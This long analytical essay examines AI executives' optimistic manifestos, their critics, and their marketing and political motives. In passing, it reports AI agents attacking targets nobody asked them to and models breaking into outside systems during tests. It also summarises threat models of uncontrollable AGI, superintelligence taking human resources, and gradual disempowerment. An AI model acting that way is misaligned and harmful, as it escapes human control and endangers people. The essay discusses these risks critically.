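In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, called himself "baseline sympathetic" to Altman's thesis. He expects the change to be gentle because important technologies usually take a long time to get from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. This reasoning supports only part of Altman's claim, since Altman expects the change to be fast as well as gentle. Pethokoukis doubted that timeline and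 saw no sign of it in broad economic data, business adoption or financial markets in mid-2025.

He also noted that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer". He read the essay as a well-timed answer to Amodei's warnings about unemployment and to a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. He thought the essay persuades by making the future seem inevitable rather than threatening, after which "resistance dissolves". He was a friendly reader, but the text he describes leaves people with less to do.

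Altman's *The Intelligence Age* also had defenders. In *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, McKay wrote "I call it conviction" about what others saw as a victory lap or speculation, while allowing that some readers would see hubris. The lawyer Ralph Losey was more cautious in EDRM's *Can AI Really Save the Future?* He wrote that people should take Altman's predictions seriously because Altman has inside knowledge, but with "a healthy dose of skepticism", and he promised to cover the risks that Altman had overlooked. He also pointed out that predictions for the next couple of decades are safe to make because nobody will remember them if they fail.

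Ralph Losey, in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, rejects the cynical view that Amodei's essay is just a sales pitch to raise money. He thinks visions like this one motivate people to do the hard work of improving AI, though he grants that money, fame and power do too. He trusts Amodei partly for his detailed arguments and partly because Amodei is a trained biophysicist with a reputation for gloom, whose years of warnings made his hope easier for Losey to believe. He calls Altman, who often makes similar predictions, a salesman.

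### Experiments with hopeful messages

The best evidence that hopeful messages can motivate people comes from research on climate change. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined the results of 46 studies. On average, messages and exercises meant to inspire hope made people slightly more willing to act on the climate or support climate policy. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, so a random person who got the hopeful message would outscore one who did not about 52% of the time. Messages that society could solve the problem had no clear effect (0.05). Messages that the reader could make a difference did somewhat better (0.18), and training programmes and simulations did much better (0.49), but each of these figures rests on only two studies. People who felt hopeful about actions they could take themselves tended to be more engaged (a correlation of 0.40),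 while those who felt hopeful because they thought climate change was no great problem tended to be less engaged (−0.40). These correlations do not show whether the hope or the engagement came first.

One experiment used texts much like a short abundance essay. In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned American adults to read one of four blog posts and analysed 382 responses. One post described a dark future in 2040 after people had failed to deal with climate change, another described a bright future after they had succeeded, and a third put the dark text before the bright one. The fourth was about washing hands. Participants then rated their feelings, how much they had mentally argued with the text, and how likely they were to take climate action in the next year. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

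| Blog post | Hope | Fear | Arguing with the text | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 2.52 | 3.88 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 3.99 | 2.07 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 3.55 | 1.63 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The bright text left people more hopeful than the dark one, but not reliably more hopeful than the text on handwashing. The differences in intention were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the combined text reacted much like readers of the dark text, which is some evidence against the idea that adding hope to a warning makes it work better. Troy and colleagues suggest that the dark half may have overshadowed the bright half by coming first. However, they found that people who felt more hopeful also intended to do more.

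Readers of the bright text felt more hopeful than readers of the handwashing text only if they had above-average faith that society could act together. People with low or average trust in government argued with the bright text more, and those who argued more intended to do less. A reader made a similar kind of argument in a comment under Pethokoukis's article, asking how anyone could expect workers to share in AI's gains when Congress couldn't even agree on a child tax credit.

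Climate change is a familiar subject with well-known remedies, and a 245-word blog post is far shorter than Amodei's essay, so these results may not carry over. No known experiment has tested the essays. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest, with a survey in which AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings or vivid scenarios, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary WIRED article about AI.

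### A vision that assumes success

One objection to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is that it assumes success and so cannot teach anyone how to achieve it. Amodei seems to recognise this gap. His later essay on risks opens with a character who would ask an alien civilisation "How did you do it?", a question the earlier essay does not answer.

The reply is that he meant to state the goal, and a person can reasonably do that without knowing how to reach it. Stating the goal is useful because people can then say whether they want it and ask whether any given policy leads there. It also shows what people would lose in a catastrophe, which is hard to see for someone who knows AI only as a chatbot.

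But a goal does not settle how people should pursue it. Readers who accept everything Amodei hopes for could equally conclude that companies should be more careful, because there is so much to lose, or that they should hurry, because people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. Amodei mostly favors caution, whereas Andreessen had favored speed a year earlier.

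## The case that the essays reassure where they should warn

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe unless someone prevents it tend to read the essays less kindly than Pethokoukis and Losey did. They mostly accept that AI could cure diseases and create great wealth, but they object that the essays describe these rewards at length and barely mention how hard it may be to survive long enough to enjoy them.

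This objection assumes that readers take the head of an AI company to be an expert on AI's dangers. If the expert sounds calm, the argument goes, readers conclude that a disaster is unlikely and ask for less precaution, such as safety tests or a slower pace, than they otherwise would. An essay can be badly argued without having this effect, so the criticism of the texts and the claim about readers need separate evidence.

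### Mowshowitz's reply to *The Gentle Singularity*

The most detailed criticism of a single essay is *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, then went through them passage by passage. He thought Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

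Altman begins by saying that the takeoff has started and that the world is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Mowshowitz replies that the world becomes weird when people build superintelligence, not when they are close to building it. If he is right, people can infer very little about what comes next from how normal 2025 was.

Altman also writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people did this in 1000 BCE too, so Altman is predicting only that people will be alive. This is a little unfair, since Altman's next paragraph says that the decade will probably be unlike any before it in other important ways. But he names no change for the worse there, and only later mentions that whole classes of jobs will go away.

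Mowshowitz's most important objection is to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He compares some events to decapitation, because nobody adapts to being dead. People also cannot adapt to losing the resources they need to live, or to competing with something far more capable than they are. Altman's example of the industrial revolution does not answer this objection, because workers then became more capable by using new tools, whereas a superintelligence could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

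Mowshowitz expects the "merge" of people and machines, which Altman thinks will come slowly, to go the way of human-computer teams in chess. After computers learned to beat humans, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a short time, but then the human stopped adding anything. Chess is an imperfect guide to the economy, because in some work customers care that a person does it. Altman makes this point when he writes that people are "hard-wired" to care about other people, and Mowshowitz allows for such jobs. Those jobs would help people earn a living, but they would not protect them from a system that nobody controls.

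### Alignment as a step in Altman's plan

Mowshowitz sums up Altman's plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and then muddling through. He complains that Altman lists alignment as a step without explaining how to achieve it.

Altman could have told readers that nobody has a solution to alignment, though it would be unreasonable to expect one in such a short essay. Suleyman did this in one sentence when he wrote that no expert he had met had a reassuring answer, so lack of space does not explain the omission.

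Critics also disagreed about Altman's example of social media feeds. Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecaster Eli Lifland, who thought it wrongly suggested that the danger lies in giving a superintelligence a short-sighted goal. Lifland worries most that people will be unable to reliably give it any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish replied that Altman had chosen the right target but was "wildly optimistic" about reaching it. Mowshowitz found the example helpful up to a point, but he argues that the feeds do what their companies want and that everyone knows how to make them serve users better. He sees this as a problem of incentives, which is much easier to solve than the general problem of alignment.

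Mowshowitz also sees a conflict between the two steps of Altman's plan. In the first, AI systems act on what people "collectively really want", and in the second, users get a lot of freedom. If one user wants something that people collectively do not, the system cannot satisfy both. Altman leaves it to society to set the limits, and Mowshowitz accuses him of calling for a conversation while avoiding it himself.

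Mowshowitz accepts one excuse for this silence. Anyone who names a painful trade-off early gets attacked for it, perhaps before people have to make the choice, and a much richer society may have better options. This is a good reason to put off some questions about jobs and welfare, but a poor one for putting off alignment, which has to come before the wealth is shared in Altman's own plan.

### The risk of spreading superintelligence widely

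Even a solution that works in OpenAI's laboratory would have to keep working in the second step, when billions of people use the system, including some who try to break it. If companies release the model's weights, they cannot take them back when someone finds a flaw.

Altman had faced a form of this objection ten years earlier, when he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI and promised to distribute AI's benefits as broadly as possible. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, responded with a parable in which leaders sent every household instructions for building a cheap nuclear device, so that no country could have a monopoly. The device exploded if anyone built it slightly wrong, and within a week both hemispheres were destroyed.

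Altman's 2025 plan partly answers the parable, because he wants a safe design before anyone hands out the instructions. Mowshowitz also worries about gradual disempowerment. If everyone hands more and more decisions to AI systems because those systems decide better, people could lose control of their future even if no system ever rebelled. Keeping superintelligence in a few hands would not solve this and would create a danger of tyranny, which Altman wants to avoid. Mowshowitz shows that wide distribution has serious drawbacks, but he does not propose a safer alternative.

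### Tegmark's case against the entente

*Machines of Loving Grace* is less open to some of these objections because Amodei says at the start that he is assuming success. His entente strategy is different, since it tells governments what to do now. In October 2024, the month the essay appeared, the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), called the strategy a delusion. His argument has four premises:

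1. If democracies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. At that pace, someone will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
4. AGI that nobody controls will take power from everyone, including the country that built it.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but in this race both sides lose massively if either finishes. The coalition would never get to use the military power or share out the benefits that Amodei describes, because it would not control the system meant to provide them.

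The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Tegmark supported it by noting that forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to a few years, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. He thought most alignment work had trained language models not to say bad things, rather than not to have bad goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids was primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that secrecy was no excuse for a company, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner to have its plan.

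These are good reasons for doubt, but they do not prove that control will come too late. Someone who thinks that outcome fairly likely might still prefer racing to letting a dictatorship win. A commenter on Tegmark's post thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. If the two are equally bad, racing makes sense only if it lowers the chance of dictatorship by more than it raises the chance of losing control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race cuts the chance of dictatorship from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 25%. The total chance of disaster then rises from 40% to 45%. Amodei's essay makes no such comparison.

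Tegmark also thinks people can have most of the abundance without the race. He proposes going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as developing medicines, preventing road deaths or teaching. Each country would set safety standards for these tools in its own interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could release AGI only once they had shown, with numbers, that it was safe enough. His model is nuclear reactors, whose builders must show a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. The proposal resembles Suleyman's series of specialised systems and has a similar weakness, because it protects people only if other countries adopt it too. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt it out of self-interest and then press everyone else to follow.

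Other critics focus on how the strategy looks to China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and the two end up in an arms race neither wanted. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else.

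### Amodei's answer in his later essays

The best reply from Amodei's 2026 essays is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead can use one of those years for safety and still be first, which a country level with its rivals cannot do. Falling behind would also be very dangerous. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a nation with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

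In that essay, he still wanted a coalition of democracies and still wanted to deny chips to its adversaries. His goals for the coalition included joint work on AI's risks but no longer included scaling quickly. He also wanted governments to be able to block models that might escape human control. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that in January he had also asked democracies not to use AI in ways that would make them more like their autocratic rivals.

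By September he had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and partly because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The last step of his plan was for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

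This is a large concession to Tegmark's second and third premises. Amodei conceded less on China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry called his warning fearmongering. So even a proposal to slow down looked hostile to China, much as the security dilemma would predict. But the two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, so they can cooperate at least a little while they compete.

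In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In that sentence, he did not specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

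The disagreement is now largely about how long alignment will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would first pause AI research, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei had suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which Lifland's group estimated would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If Amodei is right that a year or two of extra work would be enough, the United States might be able to take that time unilaterally, but if Lifland is right, its lead is too short and Tegmark's conclusion mostly holds.

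In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Amodei was still reassuring readers. He was frustrated that Amodei felt obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserted, without much argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

### What Altman wrote in 2015

Altman wrote about superintelligence differently in early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, than he did in 2025. In two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence, he explained why people should fear it (*Machine intelligence, part 1*) and asked governments to regulate it (*Machine intelligence, part 2*). He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Amodei.

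| Subject | The 2015 posts | The essays of 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "Probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | "Serious challenges" |
| How it could happen | A system that does not care about people takes the resources they need | A small misalignment affects many users; feeds keep people scrolling |
| Speed | Progress might suddenly "go vertical", or be too gradual to notice | "One smooth curve" |
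| AI that improves itself | A human should have to approve each round | A "larval version" has begun and will help research |
| Who should act | Governments, with a new agency in the United States | "We", and society |
| A good outcome | Possible, but "not the default case" | A future "so bright" that no one can do it justice |

In 2015, Altman explained the danger briefly and clearly. He wrote that people wash their hands to get rid of bacteria that are in their way, not because they wish the bacteria ill. A superintelligence might treat people similarly while pursuing some other goal. Asked how humanity could survive such a system, he answered that it "may not be possible". His later essays never suggest this idea.

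He was also much more specific about what to do. He wanted regulators to watch for groups making unusual progress and to inspect companies' systems from time to time. Beyond a certain level, developers might have to work on computers cut off from the internet and let outsiders review parts of their code. He doubted that these measures would stop anything except accidents, but thought them worth trying. He also considered the objection that regulation would let another country get there first, and replied that American companies were so far ahead that a little regulation would not erase their lead.

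In 2015, Altman already thought that the change might be gradual and that superintelligence could solve many serious problems, though he did not expect it to do so by default. But at the time he described a merger of humans and machines as the most optimistic way of living with superintelligence, while in *The Gentle Singularity* he writes that "the merge happens slowly", as if it were under way.

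### A changed belief or a changed audience

Altman may simply have become less worried. In 2015 he imagined a program that pursued a crude target with no regard for people. By 2025 his company had spent years releasing systems that follow instructions in ordinary language, and he had come to think that gradual release was the best way to make AI safe. A reader could reasonably find this encouraging, although it is weak evidence about systems much stronger than any he had released.

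The dates make it less plausible that Altman's beliefs changed much. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That same year, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* found that an OpenAI post on governing superintelligence echoed what he had written in 2015. If he stopped believing in the danger before *The Intelligence Age*, he did so within sixteen months of signing, and neither that essay nor *The Gentle Singularity* mentions a change of mind.

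Altman's audience had changed a great deal. In 2015 he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he could joke in public about the apocalypse. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quoted him predicting that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Ten years later he was writing for customers, investors and governments, any of whom could cause his company trouble if he frightened them. A commenter on *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, an online repost, thought the old posts honestly described his views because he had no personal stake in AGI at the time. The commenter also thought Altman was still sincerely concerned about alignment, and had perhaps decided to build AGI before somebody else did.

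Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post. Coxon did not name Altman, and he was explaining his resignation, so this is only weak evidence about any one essay.

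A change of audience therefore explains the softer language better than a change of belief, though both may have played a part. Either way, readers missed something important. If Altman had found reasons to worry less, they would have been among the most useful things he could have published.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei complained that public discussion had swung from exaggerated doom to opportunity, even though he thought real danger was much nearer in 2026 than in 2023. He did not blame his own October 2024 essay, which many people read as part of that swing.

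### Evidence that calm messages lower people's guard

The evidence on how the essays affected readers is indirect. Geiger and colleagues found a link between making light of climate change and being less engaged. One would expect this link if reassurance reduces the demand for precaution, but it does not show which came first.

Losey's review shows what the first part of the effect might look like. Losey wrote that "almost everyone is panicking about a potential robot apocalypse" and found Amodei's optimism "a breath of fresh air". If other readers share his trust in an author known for gloom, a hopeful essay from such an author may reassure them more than one from a habitual optimist. But Losey is one enthusiastic reader, and he still took AI's risks seriously despite his relief.

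Public opinion gives some reason to doubt that the essays calmed many people. By June 2026, Amodei was describing "a remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI. He rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs better marketing, and wrote that people worry because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real". The essays did not prevent this backlash, but they might have made it smaller or delayed it, or reassured officials and investors more than everyone else. To test whether the essays reassure readers, researchers could give one group Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* as published and another group a copy with an added sentence saying that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. They could then ask both groups how much testing they want before companies release a superintelligence.

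## The case that the essays are marketing

Many journalists had a simpler explanation for the essays' cheerful tone: the authors had something to sell. Their companies needed investors who would pay for computers years before any profit, as well as customers and researchers whom every rival also wanted. An appealing picture of the future could help attract all three.

Axios made the case the week Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, calling his answers to sceptics "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics". It read the essay as telling engineers to trust that better technology was coming, investors that the eventual payoff would be too big for them to worry about the next quarter, and everyone else to wait for AI to teach their children and look after their health. OpenAI was reportedly close to raising around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which Axios said gave Altman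 "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI might become. In its September 2025 guide to the genre, Axios extended the argument to the whole industry and predicted that companies with "impossibly high targets" would sooner or later face a "sobering reset".

An essay can help a company raise money even if its author wrote it for another reason, and an author who wrote it to raise money may still believe all of it. Much of the evidence that the essays are marketing is about their timing, which may help show why an author wrote an essay but is very little help in judging whether he believes it.

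### What the companies were raising and launching

Nine days after Altman's essay, OpenAI announced in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The next day it announced a $4 billion credit line, which it said brought the money it could draw on to more than $10 billion (*New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility*, 2024). O'Brien called the round one of the biggest in American history and part of OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit roots (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*, 2024).

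Anthropic was looking for money too. On the day Altman's essay appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in early talks to raise new funding* (2024) relayed a report that the company might seek a valuation of up to $40 billion. Anthropic was also due to present to investors at a private Morgan Stanley conference in October, the month Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. On 22 November, six weeks after that essay, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest another $4B in Anthropic* (2024) reported the next large investment, which brought Amazon's total to $8 billion, according to Anthropic.

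Zuckerberg had already spent heavily when he wrote his letter. *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) listed a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI that brought its founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead the project. Meta had also offered researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and was spending tens of billions a year on infrastructure. It reported its quarterly results a few hours after the letter came out.

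| Essay | Money | Launches and hiring |
|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, 23 September 2024 | $6.6 billion round announced 9 days later, credit line 10 days later | o1, a model trained to reason at length, 11 days earlier |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 11 October 2024 | Early talks about a valuation of up to $40 billion | Improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same month |
| *Three Observations*, 9 February 2025 | Talks with the Japanese investor SoftBank, which led to a $40 billion round in March | OpenAI's first television advertisement the same day |
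| *The Gentle Singularity*, 10 June 2025 | No new round, but most of the $40 billion still to arrive | o3-pro, a stronger reasoning model, the same day |
| *Personal Superintelligence*, 30 July 2025 | Quarterly results the same day | Costly hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory |
| *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 6 November 2025 | Quarterly results 8 days earlier | Microsoft's new superintelligence team the same day |

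### Why a match in timing proves little

Every essay in the table has a matching event, but almost any other date would have one too. If a company has six newsworthy events a year, evenly spaced, every day of the year falls within about a month of one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have many more than six. For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported another funding round in May 2026, and Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* the following month. In that essay he wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's, which is an odd thing to tell investors if his only aim is to raise money.

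Zuckerberg's letter came out on the same day as Meta's quarterly results. A letter published on a random day would coincide with them about 1% of the time, so he or his staff very probably chose the date. That suggests he wanted shareholders to read the letter before they heard how much he was spending, though he would also want that if he believed in the plan.

There is also little sign that Altman's essay changed the price of OpenAI's shares. Nearly two weeks before he published it, reporters wrote that the company was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. If that valuation left out the new money, as such figures often do, adding the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised gives almost exactly the $157 billion valuation it announced in October. The essay may still have reassured investors who had not yet signed, or helped with later rounds.

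In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer and investor M.G. Siegler considered several reasons for the timing of Altman's essay, including the launch of o1, the funding round, the backlash that such a large round might provoke, and a wish to coin a phrase. He settled on the United Nations General Assembly, whose annual debate opened the day after the essay appeared. He read the essay as a request to governments for the energy and chips that private money alone could not provide. That is still a kind of sales pitch, but it explains the passage about infrastructure better than the funding round does. Pethokoukis's explanation of *The Gentle Singularity* doesn't depend on a funding round either. He saw that essay as a reply to Amodei's warnings about jobs.

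In January 2025, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman tried to calm the hype, which he might have used to attract investors. This counts against the view that he promotes AI at every opportunity, but a careful salesman would also want to keep expectations of the next product low enough to meet, while keeping hopes for the 2030s high.

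### What journalists put first

News stories about the essays seldom began with the risks. Siegler expected Altman's remark about superintelligence arriving in "a few thousand days" to get all the attention, and VentureBeat put "superintelligence soon" in its headline. The phrase allows a wide range of dates. ChatGPT calculated 11 December 2032 for Siegler, based on 3,000 days, but he thought anything under 10,000 days would count, which extends the range to February 2052.

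Journalists covering Amodei led with cures, utopia and money. The Verge's headline said he "thinks AI will lead to a utopia — he just needs $7 billion first", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI’s Promise* (2024). Quartz opened its story by declaring Anthropic ready to solve all the world's problems if it could raise billions of dollars. The headline of Windows Central's *Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner* paired solutions to the world's problems with a cost of "trillions". Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* pointed out that Amodei had warned his peers against grandiosity, and said he then "proceeds to do that exact thing".

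Zuckerberg's letter got a cooler reception. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* complained that he did not explain how the technology would help humanity. In Fortune, Goldman found the pitch "strangely small" compared with the investment, and asked whether Meta should at least mention curing cancer. She also wondered whether even the best-paid researchers need an inspiring mission, which suggests she thought the letter was a weak recruiting pitch, if Zuckerberg meant it as one.

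| Outlet | Essay | Main point of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | *The Intelligence Age* | A date: superintelligence "soon" |
| Heise | *The Intelligence Age* | A new "age of intelligence" |
| The Verge | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Utopia, for $7 billion |
| Windows Central | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Great benefits at a cost of trillions |
| Sherwood News | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Yet another manifesto |
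| Engadget | *Personal Superintelligence* | A "confusing vision" |
| Fortune | *Personal Superintelligence* | Billions spent on an "underwhelming" pitch |

None of these headlines mentions safety. The articles contained a little about it, as Quartz and Windows Central both quoted Amodei's statement that everyone, including AI companies, must help prevent the risks. But when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the headlines focused on his blunt account of the risks and his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years.

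These stories support the view that the essays publicised AI's benefits far more than its dangers. They give weaker support to the idea that the essays worked as advertising, because several of the stories reported the downsides alongside the promised benefits, which an advertiser would not usually want.

### A redaction and a Super Bowl advertisement

The artist Ben Grosser criticised *The Intelligence Age* by deleting most of Altman's text within three days of its publication. He added no words of his own and left phrases such as "accelerated", "dramatically more", "much more" and "better with scale". Near the end, Altman had written that people should start working to "maximize AI's benefits while minimizing its harms". Grosser cut both the benefits and the harms, leaving only "more" to maximize. One could do this to many texts, and the result is satire rather than measurement, but it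 shows how much of Altman's argument rests on scale.

OpenAI then used the essay's title for an advertisement. In February 2025 it bought a minute of television time during the Super Bowl. Xataka On's *OpenAI Wants to Become a Household Name* put the cost at $14 million and gave the title as *The Intelligence Age*. The advertisement showed sixteen steps of human progress, from fire to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* credited the phrase to Altman and closed with a promise from his essay that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Altman published *Three Observations* the same day.

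The advertisement was for people who were undecided about AI. In an OpenAI event notice, Kate Rouch, the company's head of marketing, said she hoped that someone in a living room would turn to a relative and ask how ChatGPT works. The company's announcement omits Altman's sentences about "extremely high-stakes challenges", and its only hint of danger is a line about helping teachers to "safely adopt AI in the classroom".

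This is better evidence than a funding date, because OpenAI's own marketing staff treated the essay as usable copy. But they did so more than four months later, and Altman may have written it sincerely, without an advertisement in mind.

### Why executives kept writing manifestos

The question came up again in August 2026, when Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of about 6,500 words. In it he predicted plenty of jobs, after Meta had cut about 8,000. The BBC asked why technology executives write these manifestos, and Slashdot's *Why Are Big Tech CEOs Writing Long Manifestos About AI?* reproduced the main answers. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, pointed to growing public anger about AI's effects on jobs and the environment. He thought the executives wanted to persuade people that the benefits would outweigh the harms, but doubted that the manifestos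 were reaching the general public.

In *Tech CEOs are writing 6,500-word manifestos. Who's actually reading?*, Wahba (2026) doubted that the public was the essays' real audience. He described a "closed loop of founders, investors and the reporters who cover them", in which each essay is a response to the last. Patrick Riccards, a communications specialist, told him that the executives were competing over whose essay was bigger. Dan Wang of Columbia Business School was more sympathetic, saying that executives have to establish what AI is useful for before they can sell it. Wahba's description fits Amodei's 14,700-word essay better than Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, which was short and came with an Instagram video.

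In Fast Company, the entrepreneur Faisal Hoque argued that the manifestos reveal what their authors still need from other people. Hoque, in *What’s up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, separated two claims that he thought the authors run together:

- **Weak inevitability.** AI will not go away, because people will not forget how to make it and companies will still want to. Hoque accepts this.
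- **Strong inevitability.** Superintelligence, enormous data centres and rapid use of AI across the economy are bound to come. Hoque rejects this, because each depends on chips, energy, land, capital, regulation and, above all, customers.

He argued that executives would not need to call the future inevitable if it were. His example is nuclear power. In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 96 in March 2026, even though people still knew how to build them. On this view, the essays are aimed at the managers who decide whether to buy AI and how fast to use it.

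The argument fits *The Gentle Singularity* well, since Altman writes there as if the takeoff could not be stopped. It fits *The Intelligence Age* less well, because in that essay he says the good outcome depends on building enough infrastructure. Amodei likewise wrote in 2024 that his better world would take "a huge amount of effort and struggle". Hoque also has a commercial interest, since he sells books and services to business leaders, the people he thinks should be making these decisions.

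Others thought the companies were mainly competing with each other. Battelle Media's *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026) reduced the debate to who will "own the customer" once people do everything through AI. Semafor noted that Zuckerberg, in his 2025 letter, portrayed unnamed rivals as autocrats who wanted a centrally planned economy. The technology writer Om Malik told Semafor that Zuckerberg's lack of a single vision has served Meta well. If he is right, the letter is a better guide to Meta's next product than to its long-term beliefs.

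By 2026, commercial motives could not fully explain why executives were writing manifestos. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) called the new manifestos "an urgent policy battle", after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The executives disagreed about who should have access to the best models, which gave them political reasons to write, and each offered a different theory of the danger.

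### A sincere believer would do the same

Most of the timeline doesn't show whether a leader is sincere or only wants money, because the events would look the same in both cases. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might well do what a cynic would do for the money alone, which is to found a company to build it, raise as much money as possible, hire the best researchers and publish an essay about the cures.

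The economics writer Noah Smith suggested a sincere motive to the BBC. He thought the executives "all feel like it's such an important moment" that they must do what they can to shape the technology's direction. He also saw some value in their discussing serious questions, such as whether companies should give away the code of a system that could kill humanity.

Statements that people made before they had much to gain are more useful, though there are fewer of them. Altman's 2015 posts predate OpenAI, and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he and other AI executives had talked about AI in existential terms for a decade. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's founders had no idea at first how they would make money (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). That is his own account, but it would be a strange way to begin a purely commercial scheme. *AI 2027*,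 a scenario that Axios included in its guide as "the other side", also predicted that AI would transform the world within a decade, and its writers had no model to sell.

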